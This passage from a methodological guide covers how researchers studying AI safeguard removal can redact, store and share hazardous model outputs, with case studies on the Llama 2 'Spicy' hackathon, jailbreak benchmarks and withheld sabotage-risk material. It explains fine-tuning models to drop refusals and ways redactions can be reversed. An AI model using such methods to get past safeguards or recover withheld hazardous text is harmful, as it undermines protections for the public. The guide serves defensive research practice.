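If the authors mark every edit, anything missing without a mark is the model's own omission. Suppose that the model had forgotten the oven temperature in its recipe. The last two steps would then read:

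> (4) Shape it, put it in a tin and leave it for another [removed: time]. (5) Bake it for [removed: time]. [output ends]

Step five has no mark for a redacted temperature, so a reader can see that the model didn't give one. This is useful and harmless in a bread recipe, but in instructions for a weapon, the same gap would tell an adversary what to look up next. In that case, the authors should describe the answer's structure and report only that the graders found it incomplete.

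## Checking that redacted text cannot be recovered

A redaction can fail because the removed text is still in the released files, or because readers can work out what is missing. In the bread recipe with its figures masked, a reader might find "220 °C" in a leftover comment in the paper's source, or might already know how hot an oven should be for bread. A file search will find the leftover comment, but checking what readers can guess requires having someone try to fill in the missing text.

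### Text that stays in the files

The best-known mistake is to draw a black box over text in a PDF. The words may remain in the file, where anyone can select and copy them. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 redaction tools and found that two left all the text in place. They also searched an archive of about 10 million US court documents and found 710 with readable text under the boxes, including many whole paragraphs.

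After a tool deletes words, the gap usually keeps their width. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" all leave the same gap, while "cat" leaves a narrower one. PDFs saved from Microsoft Word reveal more, because Word shifts letters by tiny amounts that depend on earlier letters in the line. Bland and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew how common each surname was would correctly guess a redacted surname about 81% of the time if it was set in 10-point Calibri in a PDF from Word 2007.

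Masked instructions are less vulnerable to this method than masked names. Digits almost always have the same width, so the gap left by a quantity shows how many digits it had but not which ones. Bland and colleagues also found that phrases of several words were too long to attack. A single ingredient is at greater risk, because few ingredients would make sense in a given recipe. Converting the page to an image helps only partly. In a test with 235,560 names, each gap width fitted about 120 names on average before conversion and about 930 afterwards.

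Replacing the words in the original document before making the PDF is a better method, and the US National Security Agency recommends it. A standard placeholder such as "[removed: amount]" has the same width whatever it replaces. Blurring a screenshot is unsafe because researchers have recovered blurred and pixelated text.

A typed placeholder removes the old words from the PDF, but they may remain in the files used to make it. About 93% of papers on arXiv, the largest preprint server, come with their source in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In LaTeX, a percent sign turns the rest of a line into a comment, which does not appear in the PDF. An author who comments out a model's answer still publishes it, because arXiv lets anyone download the source. Authors cannot avoid this by uploading only the PDF, since arXiv does not accept PDFs made with LaTeX.

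Such leftover material is common. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined all 2.7 million arXiv submissions with available source up to the end of 2025. To exclude standard templates, they counted only material that appeared in at most two submissions. By this measure, 75% of submissions contained comments, 25% contained files that the paper did not need, and 88% contained at least one kind of hidden information, including metadata. Seventy-four submissions included a complete Git repository with its editing history. Another 269 used LaTeX packages meant for redaction, such as one that prints a black bar but leaves the words in the source.

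Most of this material is harmless, but a local language model classified 44% of the comments as academic text, such as deleted paragraphs and earlier wordings. A discarded example output would belong in that category. In 2023, readers found commented-out passages about toxic output in the source of a paper on GPT-4.

Two smaller studies also found a lot of unneeded material. Apruzzese and Fass (2026) examined about 600,000 submissions from 2015 to 2025 and found that 27% of the data was not needed to produce the papers. Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, collected more than 12 million comments from 100,000 submissions. Downloading the submissions cost them $37, and they estimated that feeding the filtered comments to a commercial language model would cost about $344. Searching for hidden text is therefore cheap, though it may still be rare. Pennekamp and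 colleagues planted web links in the source of one of their own submissions, and nobody had visited the links that were visible only in the source. This is weak evidence, because it covers one submission and someone could read the comments without following any links.

Cleaning software helps, but authors should check its output by inspecting the cleaned folder and comparing the new PDF with the old one. Pennekamp and colleagues tested Google's `arxiv_latex_cleaner`, which arXiv recommends, on 2.32 million papers. In half of them, it left unneeded files or deleted necessary ones. Their own tool, ALC-NG, removes more, but the cleaned source produced a visually identical PDF for only 87% of the papers.

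Uploading a corrected version to arXiv does not remove the earlier one. Pennekamp and colleagues downloaded the source of many superseded versions. After they warned affected authors, seven replied that they had uploaded a clean version, unaware that the old source was still public. Apruzzese and Fass state that new source files overwrite the old ones, but they used a bulk copy of arXiv that holds only one version of each paper, which may explain the disagreement. Authors can ask arXiv to take source files down, but other sites may already have copies.

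Code repositories have a similar problem, because deleting a file from the current version leaves it in the history. Dubniczky and colleagues cite a scan of GitHub that found leaked secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. That scan looked for access and cryptographic keys with distinctive formats. A hazardous answer has no such format, so a standard scanner would probably miss it. The safest approach is to publish the code from a new repository with no history.

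An example masked in the paper may still appear in full in the released results file or the judge model's comments. To catch such copies, the team can bring the whole release into the controlled store, unpack every archive, and search the files for any run of six or more words from a restricted output. Because this search will miss paraphrases and text in images, someone who did not prepare the release should also look through the files.

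### Text that readers can guess

Most research on restoring redacted text concerns personal data. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had language models fill in names, dates, places and similar details that had been masked in documents, and varied how much background material the models could search. The table shows how often the smaller of their two models, which they trained for the task, restored the masked text word for word.

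| Documents | No background | General background | Other documents unmasked | Original also available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6% | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| Court rulings | 1% | 11% | 14% | 66% |
| Synthetic clinical notes | 18% | 19% | 42% | 91% |

The last column shows that the model could restore most of the gaps when it could search the original text, so one forgotten copy can undo most of the redaction. The result for clinical notes also suggests a risk for papers with several examples. Some patients had more than one note, so a detail masked in one could appear in another. Similarly, if a paper prints two bread recipes and masks the oven temperature in only one, readers can probably infer it from the other.

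These percentages may not apply to technical instructions. A stranger's surname is arbitrary, but physics and chemistry constrain the oven temperature in a bread recipe, so a model that has never seen the recipe can make a good guess. Exact matching also understates the risk, because a guess of 225 °C would bake much the same loaf as the original 220 °C. On the court rulings without background, the larger model restored under 1% of gaps exactly, but about a quarter of the words in its guesses appeared in the originals.

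Other studies score partial recovery. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) has Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reconstruct redacted passages and measures the share of removed words it gets right, ignoring trivial ones such as "the". In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) scored meaning instead of words. They listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from a set of 514 texts from individuals, companies and governments, then checked which statements remained after redaction. Scoring meaning suits instructions better, because a reader who learns that the oven must be "very hot" has learned something useful even without the original words.

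The closest work to redacting technical instructions concerns trade secrets. Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *RedAct*, studied the step-by-step records that AI agents produce as they work, which can reveal private formulas, thresholds and procedures. They gave agents 75 specialised tasks, with open-source instructions standing in for a company's private ones. The agents completed 45.2% of their attempts without the instructions and 58.1% with them. With instructions that a model had extracted from another agent's records, they completed 53.9% when the records were unredacted and 46.1% when the records had been redacted first.

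The agents succeeded in 46.1% of attempts with the records and 45.2% without them, so they could already do most of that work unaided. Without this baseline, the 46.1% might look like a serious leak. Xu and colleagues measured what agents could do with the records, not whether anyone could restore the missing words, and none of their tasks involved hazardous text. A test of masked examples still needs the same kind of baseline.

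### A recovery test with a control

Suppose a team plans to print five bread recipes with 40 details masked. A baker and a language model running on the team's own machine try to recover the details in two rounds. In the first round, they see only the prompts, and each writes the fullest recipes they can. A grader with the originals counts how many of the 40 details appear in either the baker's or the model's answers. In the second round, they see the masked recipes and fill in the gaps. Together they recover 15 details in the first round, and the same 15 plus three more in the second.

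The excerpts therefore account for at most three of the 18 restored details, and a second attempt without them might have found some of those three anyway. If the team had skipped the first round, it would have known only that testers restored 45% of the details, and might have blamed the masking. But the prompts had already revealed 15 details, so masking could protect only the other 25. The excerpts may have exposed three of those 25, or 12%.

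The 15 details could still be harmful despite this result. They may be common knowledge, in which case masking them protects little, or the prompts may reveal too much, in which case the team should consider withholding the prompts. Even the three details could pose a large risk, because one of them could be the detail that a novice most needs. The team should find out what revealed each of the three.

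A more skilled tester might also restore more details. Even if nobody had restored any of the 40, the true recovery rate could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the gaps are independent, but details in the same recipe are usually related, so the true rate could be higher. The test also doesn't assess the words left visible, which may describe a hazardous method even if nobody can fill the gaps.

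The choice of test model can make a redaction look safer than it is. A model with safeguards may refuse to fill the gaps, and the team should not count a refusal as a failed recovery. The tampered model that wrote the recipes is also a poor choice, because it may reproduce them from the prompts alone, which would hide whatever the excerpts add. A different open-weight model that will answer would be better.

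The team should decide beforehand how close a guess must be to count as a recovery and how many guesses each tester gets. It can also make the test stricter by showing the model a few pairs of masked and original text, as in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025), which tested a method that protects privacy by altering individual words. A third round with the complete draft would catch redacted details that another example, a caption or an appendix reveals.

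*CIPHER* (2026) asks the same questions about redacted records and about versions with the gaps filled, then reports the difference in performance. This comparison is useful for measuring what readers lose, because it shows how much the missing information matters for answering the questions. It does not measure whether someone could recover that information, so it cannot replace the test with the baker.

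The recovery test has to run inside the controlled store, because a successful test recreates the text that the team removed, and the grader's marks show which guesses are correct. The model has to run there too, so that no outside company receives the excerpts or the guesses. Pennekamp and colleagues used a local model for the same reason when they sorted authors' comments. The guesses and marks should stay in the store under the same rules as the originals, and only the counts should leave it.

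If an excerpt reveals too much, the team can mask more of it or replace it with a description of its structure. It should then repeat the test with a different baker, since the first may remember the answers.

### Release checklist

The team should complete these checks before its first upload, because it may not be able to recall every copy afterwards.

| Item | What to check |
|---|---|
| Paper | Type placeholders into the original document. Copy all the text out of the finished PDF and read it. Complete the recovery test. |
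| Source | Put only the necessary files in a new folder. Remove comments, bibliography notes and image metadata, then rebuild the PDF and compare it with the original. |
| Code | Publish from a new repository. Clear saved outputs from notebooks and remove logs and links to private documents. |
| Data | Open every results file. Check judge comments and error messages as well as the answers, and apply the same masks as in the paper. |
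| Slides | Delete text hidden behind shapes, speaker notes and the cropped parts of images. Check the exported file too. |
| Earlier preprint versions | Compare the masks with every version already posted, including its source. If one shows the removed text, ask the server to take it down and start the team's leak procedure. |

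## Giving reviewers and other researchers access to withheld outputs

A peer reviewer may doubt that the mechanics in the bicycle study found complete repair instructions, and another team may want to regrade the answers on a different scale. Both need to see the withheld text, because published counts and redacted examples don't contain enough detail to check or regrade the answers. The authors can show withheld text to outsiders in five main ways.

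| Route | Who checks the reader | What can leak | After the authors move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-only appendix | The conference or journal, mainly for expertise and conflicts of interest | Copies on reviewers' computers, or the whole file if the venue publishes it | Access ends with the review |
| Copy held by an editor | The editor | Copies in the journal's email and submission system | Access lasts if the journal has agreed to keep the file |
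| Supervised viewing | The team or its institution | Whatever readers remember, write down or photograph | Access lasts while someone can run the sessions |
| Managed access through an institution | A committee or data office | Copies given to approved readers | Access can last for years if the institution has money and a successor |
| Request to the author | The author alone | Emails and every recipient's copy | Access often ends when the author changes jobs |

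An editor's copy is most useful in a later dispute, for instance if someone claims that the team altered its outputs. The editor doesn't need to be able to read the copy, so the team can give the journal an encrypted file and leave the key with the university. Neither can then open the file alone. The journal should agree in writing how long it will keep the file, because editors change jobs.

Supervised viewing lets a reader see the text in a room or on a remote screen connected to the controlled store, but not download it. The UK Data Service provides this kind of remote access to confidential social and economic data through SecureLab, and its staff check researchers' results before releasing them. Supervised viewing suits a reviewer who wants to read 20 answers, while someone who wants to regrade thousands could send a scoring script to run inside the store.

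### Conference supplements that become public

Some conferences later publish the supplementary files that authors upload for reviewers. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) neither published nor archived supplementary material. As of 2026, it publishes the original submission and supplementary material for every accepted paper, along with the reviews, rebuttals and discussion. A team that put a restricted answer in its supplementary file in 2026, as it had in 2025, could have made that answer public if its paper was accepted.

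Cutting the answer from the final version would not have kept it from the public, because ICML also publishes the original submission. Authors cannot upload a corrected version while they respond to reviewers. If ICML rejects a paper, its authors can choose whether to make the submission public.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, asks authors to put text appendices in the same PDF as the paper, and code or data in a separate ZIP file of up to 100 megabytes. Reviewers have to keep submissions confidential, but the final PDF also includes the text appendices, so authors would have to remove anything meant only for reviewers. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers. If a reviewer quotes a hazardous sentence, or an author pastes the whole output into a reply, that text could become public even though the paper never contained it.

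ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, also accepts supplementary text and code, which it encourages but does not require reviewers to read. An ICLR supplement is an especially poor place for withheld text because the conference has long posted submissions publicly during review.

USENIX Security expects authors to share their artifacts, such as code and data, by default and to explain why they cannot share the rest. A team that withholds hazardous outputs can give its reasons in that explanation and in the ethics section that both USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require, but this does not let reviewers check the outputs.

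Confidentiality rules restrain honest reviewers. ICML, for example, forbids them to share submissions without the programme chairs' approval. But other people besides the three or so reviewers can open a file. At NeurIPS, these include the organisers who oversee the reviewers and, if someone flags the paper, ethics reviewers. The website can also leak information. In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, which all three machine-learning conferences use to manage reviews, exposed the names of anonymous reviewers. ICML is doubling its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for security audits and rewards for people who report flaws.

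The safest policy is to upload nothing that would be dangerous to publish, and to offer reviewers a supervised viewing instead. Anonymity makes this harder, because NeurIPS requires authors to let reviewers browse linked material anonymously, while a controlled store has to record who opened each file. An intermediary, such as another university's data office, could check the reviewer's identity and run the session without telling either side the other's name. The team should ask the programme chairs about this before the submission deadline, because reviewers have no duty to read supplementary material, let alone attend a viewing.

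Datasets are easier to restrict. NeurIPS lets reviewers know the authors' names if the data sit on an institution's platform that restricts access for ethical reasons. Its dataset hosting guide also compares platforms by whether they offer private preview links and gated access, which requires users to get permission before downloading. These options could work for a set of graded outputs. A private link protects less than a gate because anyone who receives it can usually pass it on.

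### Reviewers who paste text into a chatbot

A reviewer who doesn't understand a passage may paste it into a hosted language model, which gives the company running the model a copy. Conferences now have rules about this, and authors can sometimes choose the stricter rule.

ICML had two policies on using language models in peer review in 2026. Policy A banned them. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. They could give the submission to a service that did not train on their data and limited how long it kept that data. ICML counted some consumer subscriptions as meeting this standard if the user had opted out of training, and acknowledged that its definition was an oversimplification.

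These conditions protect an unpublished idea better than they protect hazardous text. Even if a company deletes its copy after 30 days, its staff might read the text before then if an automatic filter flags it. Authors could require Policy A for their paper, and a team that submits anything sensitive should do so. But even Policy A excused accidental use of language models inside tools such as web search and grammar checkers, which may also send text to another company.

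In 2026, NeurIPS is running an experiment in which some reviewers may use a language model provided through OpenReview. Main-track reviewers may not use any other model. NeurIPS logs everything participating reviewers type into the model and everything it returns. The researchers running the experiment replace people's identities with random codes, but this does not remove dangerous instructions from the log. They include a paper only if its authors consent, so a team studying hazardous outputs should decline. NeurIPS bans reviewers from using language models in its separate track for evaluations and datasets, where many studies of model safeguards would fit.

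In 2026, ICLR instead required people to disclose any use of a language model and held reviewers responsible for what they submit. With disclosure, the organisers learn about a copy only after a reviewer has made it. None of these rules physically prevents copying, which is another reason to show sensitive text on a supervised screen.

### The NeurIPS question about high-risk releases

Question 11 of the checklist in every NeurIPS paper asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The guidance suggests restricting access, adding safety filters or requiring users to follow usage guidelines. NeurIPS acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

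Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that they release the code and aggregate results for *JailBound*, a framework for testing jailbreaks, but withhold sensitive attack records, generated prompts and model checkpoints. This list makes clear what is missing, but it would be more useful to other researchers if it also said whether they could apply to see the withheld records, and to whom.

Question 11 covers only released data and models. A team that studies tampering but releases neither could reasonably answer "not applicable" and still print a dangerous transcript in an appendix. Such a team should nonetheless use the justification to describe how it handled its example outputs.

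The checklist's guidance on reproducibility also supports managed access. It allows authors to limit access to a closed model, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. The same reasoning applies to withheld outputs. NeurIPS does not require authors to publish everything, but a paper that withholds its main evidence and offers no way to check it would fit this guidance badly.

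### When the author decides alone

Offering withheld material on request takes an author almost no effort, which may explain why the offer is so common. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested attacks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and withheld the prompts that succeeded. According to its disclosure statement, researchers who want the full artifacts for replication can ask the author directly. The paper also withholds descriptions of two of the test objectives and offers summaries of them to "verified AI safety researchers".

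The statement doesn't explain how a researcher becomes verified, what conditions apply or how long the offer lasts. It also requires verification for the summaries but not for the full artifacts, which are presumably more sensitive. Owiredu-Ashley may well check every applicant carefully, but readers can't tell. The author is an independent researcher, so there may be no institution to answer requests later.

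Offers to share data often fail even when the data is harmless. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) covers 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data. When contacted, about 93% of these authors declined or did not reply. *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age* (Vines, Albert and colleagues, 2014) found that the odds of a dataset still existing fell by 17% for each year since publication.

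Teams should refuse some requests for hazardous outputs, because not every applicant should have them. But a qualified researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether the team judged the request unsafe, missed the email or deleted the file. A team can make its offer of access more reliable by giving an institutional address that several people read, naming who decides, and promising an answer within a month. It should also give the date it plans to delete the outputs.

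The people who decide on access need a way to check applicants. They can confirm employment through the institution's public contact details, because anyone can set up a convincing email address. They can then ask what the applicant wants to test, which outputs are necessary and where the applicant will keep them. An applicant who only wants to check a compliance rate needs labels rather than complete answers. A researcher without an employer could give two references and work in a supervised session. Members of the trusted networks described by the Frontier Model Forum would be easier to check, but giving access only to them would exclude many of the people most likely to question a company's results.

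### Redacting the bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin produced viruses related to H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government said it would arrange to give those details to scientists with a legitimate need.

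No such arrangement existed. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, keep the details secure and take responsibility for leaks. Health agencies in countries where the virus was circulating had a strong claim to the information, so the list of recipients could have been long. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 doubted that anyone could solve these problems soon, and preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay.

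The law made the plan harder to carry out. The public can request US agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency that held the details might have had to defend keeping them secret. Restricting the results could also have disqualified them from the export-control exemption for fundamental research, which matters when many of the intended readers are abroad. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

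In March 2012, the board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts and hearing more about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board changed its advice partly because it had reassessed the hazard, so the case doesn't prove that selective access was impossible. But its original advice depended on a system that nobody had built, and the authors could not wait indefinitely for one. A team planning to withhold outputs should find an institution to hold them before it submits the paper.

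### Tiered access through IBBIS

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) provided this kind of access for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders would still recognise them. Some programs missed many of the redesigned proteins. Improved versions of the software caught about 97% of the redesigns judged most likely to keep their function. A full release would have given readers a large set of designs made to test the software's weaknesses.

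The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, manages access to the withheld data and code, which are divided into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and biosecurity experts review the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything.

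Microsoft, whose researchers led the project, gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this work. The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material once it is no longer hazardous, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An offer to share withheld outputs through one author's email account lacks these protections.

The scheme still has weaknesses. An approved recipient can leak a file, and an agreement only makes that less likely. One of the paper's authors worked at IBBIS, so the organisation that controls access is not completely independent of the study. The scheme is only a year old, so it is too early to know whether it will outlast the people who set it up.

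The bicycle study's team could ask its university's research-data office to hold the 171 restricted answers and have two people outside the project, one of them a mechanic, decide on requests for access. An endowment would be excessive for so few answers. Laboratories doing similar work could share one such office and split the cost. The office should publish how many requests it receives and approves each year, so that outsiders can see whether requests are actually granted.

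### Vouching for text that readers cannot see

Most readers will never apply for access, but they can still learn about the withheld material if an outsider reads it and publishes an account. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for example responses that are too sensitive to print.

Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its 2025 report on sabotage risk, which assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might undermine people's work or safety measures on its own initiative. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to unredacted material. METR published its own review, agreeing that the risk was very low but disagreeing with parts of Anthropic's argument.

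METR's disagreements make its agreement more believable because they suggest that Anthropic did not control what METR wrote. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR depended on Anthropic for access. Reading a complete report is also different from checking the raw transcripts behind it. An outsider who vouches for a tampering study should therefore state which files she saw, who selected them, who paid her and whether the authors could change her text.

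### Sixty transcripts chosen at random

Checking every output may take too long, but a random sample can limit how many errors remain. Suppose the bicycle team publishes a grade and a short description for every output. An outside mechanic draws 60 outputs at random from a large class, compares each with its description and finds no mistakes. If a share *p* of the class were misdescribed, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be:

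(1 − *p*)^60

This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The mechanic can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of the class is misdescribed. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. If she finds one mistake in the 60, the bound rises to nearly 8%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 outputs without a mistake.

A sample of the same size is more informative for a small class. The restricted class has only 171 outputs, so 60 is more than a third of it. If seven or more were misdescribed, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. A sample with no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that at most six outputs, or 3.5% of the class, are misdescribed.

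The mechanic should sample the restricted class separately. A random sample of 60 from all 4,800 outputs would contain only about two restricted answers on average. Even if the team had misdescribed all 171 restricted answers, the sample would include none of them about 11% of the time. Finding no errors in such a sample would mostly confirm that the team can recognise refusals and answers about scooters.

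These figures also hold only if the mechanic notices every mistake. If she misses one in five, the bound for a large class rises from about 5% to about 6%. She and the team should agree beforehand on what counts as a misdescription, since a one-grade disagreement over a borderline answer is less serious than calling an empty answer complete.

The mechanic has to draw the 60 herself from a full list of output codes, because the calculation doesn't apply if the team chooses them. The team could also leave awkward outputs off the list, so she should check that it has all 4,800 entries, including failures and empty replies.

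### Proving that a file has not changed

The team could still edit an output after publishing its description and before the mechanic opens the file. Publishing a cryptographic checksum with the paper makes such an edit detectable. A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same checksum under a standard method such as SHA-256. A later checker recalculates the checksum from the stored file and compares it with the published one.

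A plain checksum can reveal short or predictable text. Suppose a withheld line reads "Bake at 220 °C for 30 minutes", and a reader has guessed everything except the temperature. The reader can calculate the checksum of the line for each of the 201 whole numbers from 100 to 300, and the one that matches the published checksum is the temperature.

To prevent this, the team adds a salt, a long random string, before calculating:

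published checksum = SHA-256(salt + file)

The reader would now have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if it has 256 random bits. The team should use a new salt for each output, keep it secret in the controlled store, and give it to a checker only along with the file. In ordinary password storage, by contrast, an attacker who steals the database often gets the salts too. The team should also keep the exact original file, because changing a line break or the character encoding changes the checksum.

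A separate checksum for each output lets the mechanic verify her 60 without seeing the other answers, whereas a single checksum for the whole results file would require her to open everything. The team should post all 4,800 checksums somewhere that records the date, and the mechanic should make her random draw only after that, so that the team can't improve the outputs she is about to read.

Checksums can't show whether the file was genuine when the team made it. Someone could type an alarming answer by hand, calculate its checksum and present it as the model's output. To test for that, a checker can rerun the tampered model inside the store with the saved prompts and settings. The new answers may not match word for word, because outputs are often partly random and can vary with hardware. But if the team reports complete repairs on 30 of 40 prompts and the rerun produces two, the checker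 has good reason to ask how the team got its outputs.

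## Whether redacted evidence is good enough

Even when evidence is carefully redacted, readers still have to decide how much to believe. A 2023 study of Llama 2 is a useful example because some doubts about it come from withheld material and others from the experiment's design. Llama 2 is long outdated, so the study is poor evidence about current models, but the dispute that followed raised most of the questions a tampering study will face.

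### The Llama 2 hackathon

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people for a hackathon at MIT. The participants ranged from complete beginners in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played bioterrorists who were open about their aims, and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers, from MIT and the non-profit SecureBio, chose this virus as a precaution. Most people now have some immunity from its descendants, and the researchers estimated that a release would have about a 95% chance of failing to spread.

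Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B, side by side, for one to three hours. "Base" was Meta's chat model with its safeguards. "Spicy" was a version that other developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning to answer anything. Gopal and colleagues then trained Spicy further on published virology papers, which made no appreciable difference. They wanted openly malicious prompts because even Llama 2 should refuse those, so Base could stand in for a future model with reliable safeguards. Base nearly always refused, and Spicy nearly always tried to answer. Six of the 17 participants did not keep strictly to malicious prompts.

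To score the results, the researchers privately mapped several ways to obtain the virus, listed the key information each one required, and checked the chat logs against the list. No participant obtained everything needed for any of them, though one came very close. When participants had missed an item, the researchers asked Spicy for it, and it could always supply the information if asked the right question. They also reported that Spicy could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, and they recommended laws to make developers liable for catastrophes.

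The paper's main figure shows each piece of key information as a bubble, with a red pepper for every participant who found it. Gopal and colleagues redacted the text in the bubbles, so readers can see how many participants found each piece but not what it was. A table sets six prompts beside the answers from both models. It prints Base's refusals almost in full, while most of Spicy's answers stop about where the specifics would begin. The researchers left out the detailed chat logs.

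A short "information hazard policy" at the end explains these choices. Gopal and colleagues selected the printed responses to avoid information that could cause significant harm and is not readily available elsewhere, and they omitted the logs for the same reason. Readers with "legitimate interests" can ask the corresponding author for more logs, and the team considers each request separately. The policy is clearer than the explanations in most of the tampering papers described earlier. However, it doesn't specify how many logs exist or how long the offer lasts, and access depends on one author's email.

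### The missing control group

The best-known criticism of this kind of evidence is *Propaganda or Science*, an essay by the blogger 1a3orn. It examines the sources that a policy paper cited for the claim that open models could help people make biological weapons. 1a3orn proposes that such evidence should show both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in laboratory work or in getting materials, a helpful model adds little danger.

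1a3orn complains that much of the cited evidence rests on one questionable experiment without a control group. That remark is about an earlier study, but the essay dismisses the hackathon as a continuation of the same pattern, "more advocacy than science". Nobody in the hackathon attempted the task with only a search engine, so it had no control group either. Suppose people using Spicy find seven of ten items and similar people using a search engine find six. Without the second group, even complete transcripts would not show that the model accounted for only one of the seven.

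1a3orn also objects to claims that rest on data no outsider can see. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models for dangerous biological knowledge. It judged that models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, though the effect was probably small at the time. 1a3orn asks what "small" meant, and whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet. Anthropic answered neither question in its post. 1a3orn accepts such statements as some evidence, but not as a sound basis for policy. Anthropic could have settled these doubts by publishing more data on its comparison, but the hackathon team had no such comparison to publish.

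One of the hackathon study's authors replied to the essay, speaking only for themselves. They agreed that a group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one beforehand but decided against it. They conceded that without that group, the paper does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. They also accepted that the team could perhaps have made the same argument without an experiment, and that it had explained its reasoning badly.

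The author still defended the paper's main claim, which is about future models. On this view, language models are useful because they act as cheap expert tutors, and a tutor can help a student even if every fact is in the textbook. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a forecast that a hackathon with a 2023 model can do little to test.

The redaction had one scientific advantage. The author pointed out that the team could still run a control group because the paper left out most of the details, which participants could otherwise have found online. Anything the control group did learn from the paper would improve its results and make the model look less useful, so this could not exaggerate the danger.

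Full transcripts would have helped with only some of the doubts about the study:

| Doubt | Would full transcripts settle it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Were Spicy's answers correct? | Mostly, for an expert reader | An outside expert's report on the logs |
| Did the team apply its checklist consistently? | Yes, if it released the checklist too | A second grader and the rate of agreement |
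| Did the most successful participants already know biology? | Only by guesswork | Each participant's training beside their score |
| Did Spicy help more than a search engine? | No | A control group |
| Would other people get similar results? | No | More than 17 participants |
| Could anyone carry out the plan? | No | A laboratory test with a harmless task |
| Will future models help more? | No | Repeating the test with newer models |

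Transcripts are the main remedy for only the first two doubts. To address the third, Gopal and colleagues could have published a column of harmless figures on participants' training, which they describe only as a range. The other four concern the design or the forecast, so publishing the full logs would not have resolved them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for assessments with clear control variables and realistic conditions, which would address most of those four without releasing any hazardous text.

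### The case for openness

The strongest reason to publish is that researchers make mistakes, and secrecy stops other people from finding them. A SecureBio employee who criticised 1a3orn explained that people who work on biological risk have often been convinced partly by examples they consider too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that someone who has misread such an example is still wrong. If nobody else can see the example, the mistake may last for years and influence laws. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants laws based on secret information has to be above reproach. It should explain its reasoning clearly and pay trusted people who disagree to examine the evidence.

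Openness can also improve defences. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, publishes the prompts that attackers used to get round safeguards. Its researchers first shared the prompts with leading AI companies. They gave three reasons for the release: the code for most of the attacks was already public, search engines could find most of the information requested in the prompts, and developers could train models to resist the published prompts.

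These reasons are good ones for a benchmark of this kind. Its standard settings also limit each answer to 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which leaves little room for a long procedure. The reasons apply less well to a tampering study that has produced verified instructions for something dangerous. Even if search engines can find most of the information, the rest may be the hazardous part. Better training also doesn't change weights that people have already downloaded.

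Advocates of openness also argue that secrecy doesn't stop capable attackers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, describe a new way to give open models hazardous chemistry skills. They acknowledge that publishing is risky, but reject withholding the findings as "security through obscurity", because attackers could discover the same weakness themselves. They told the model developers before publishing.

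Yet Kaunismaa and colleagues also withhold their exact tasks, their marking schemes and examples for several prompts because the content is sensitive. Developers need to know that a weakness exists before they can respond to it, but they don't need a marking scheme for chemical weapons.

### The case for withholding

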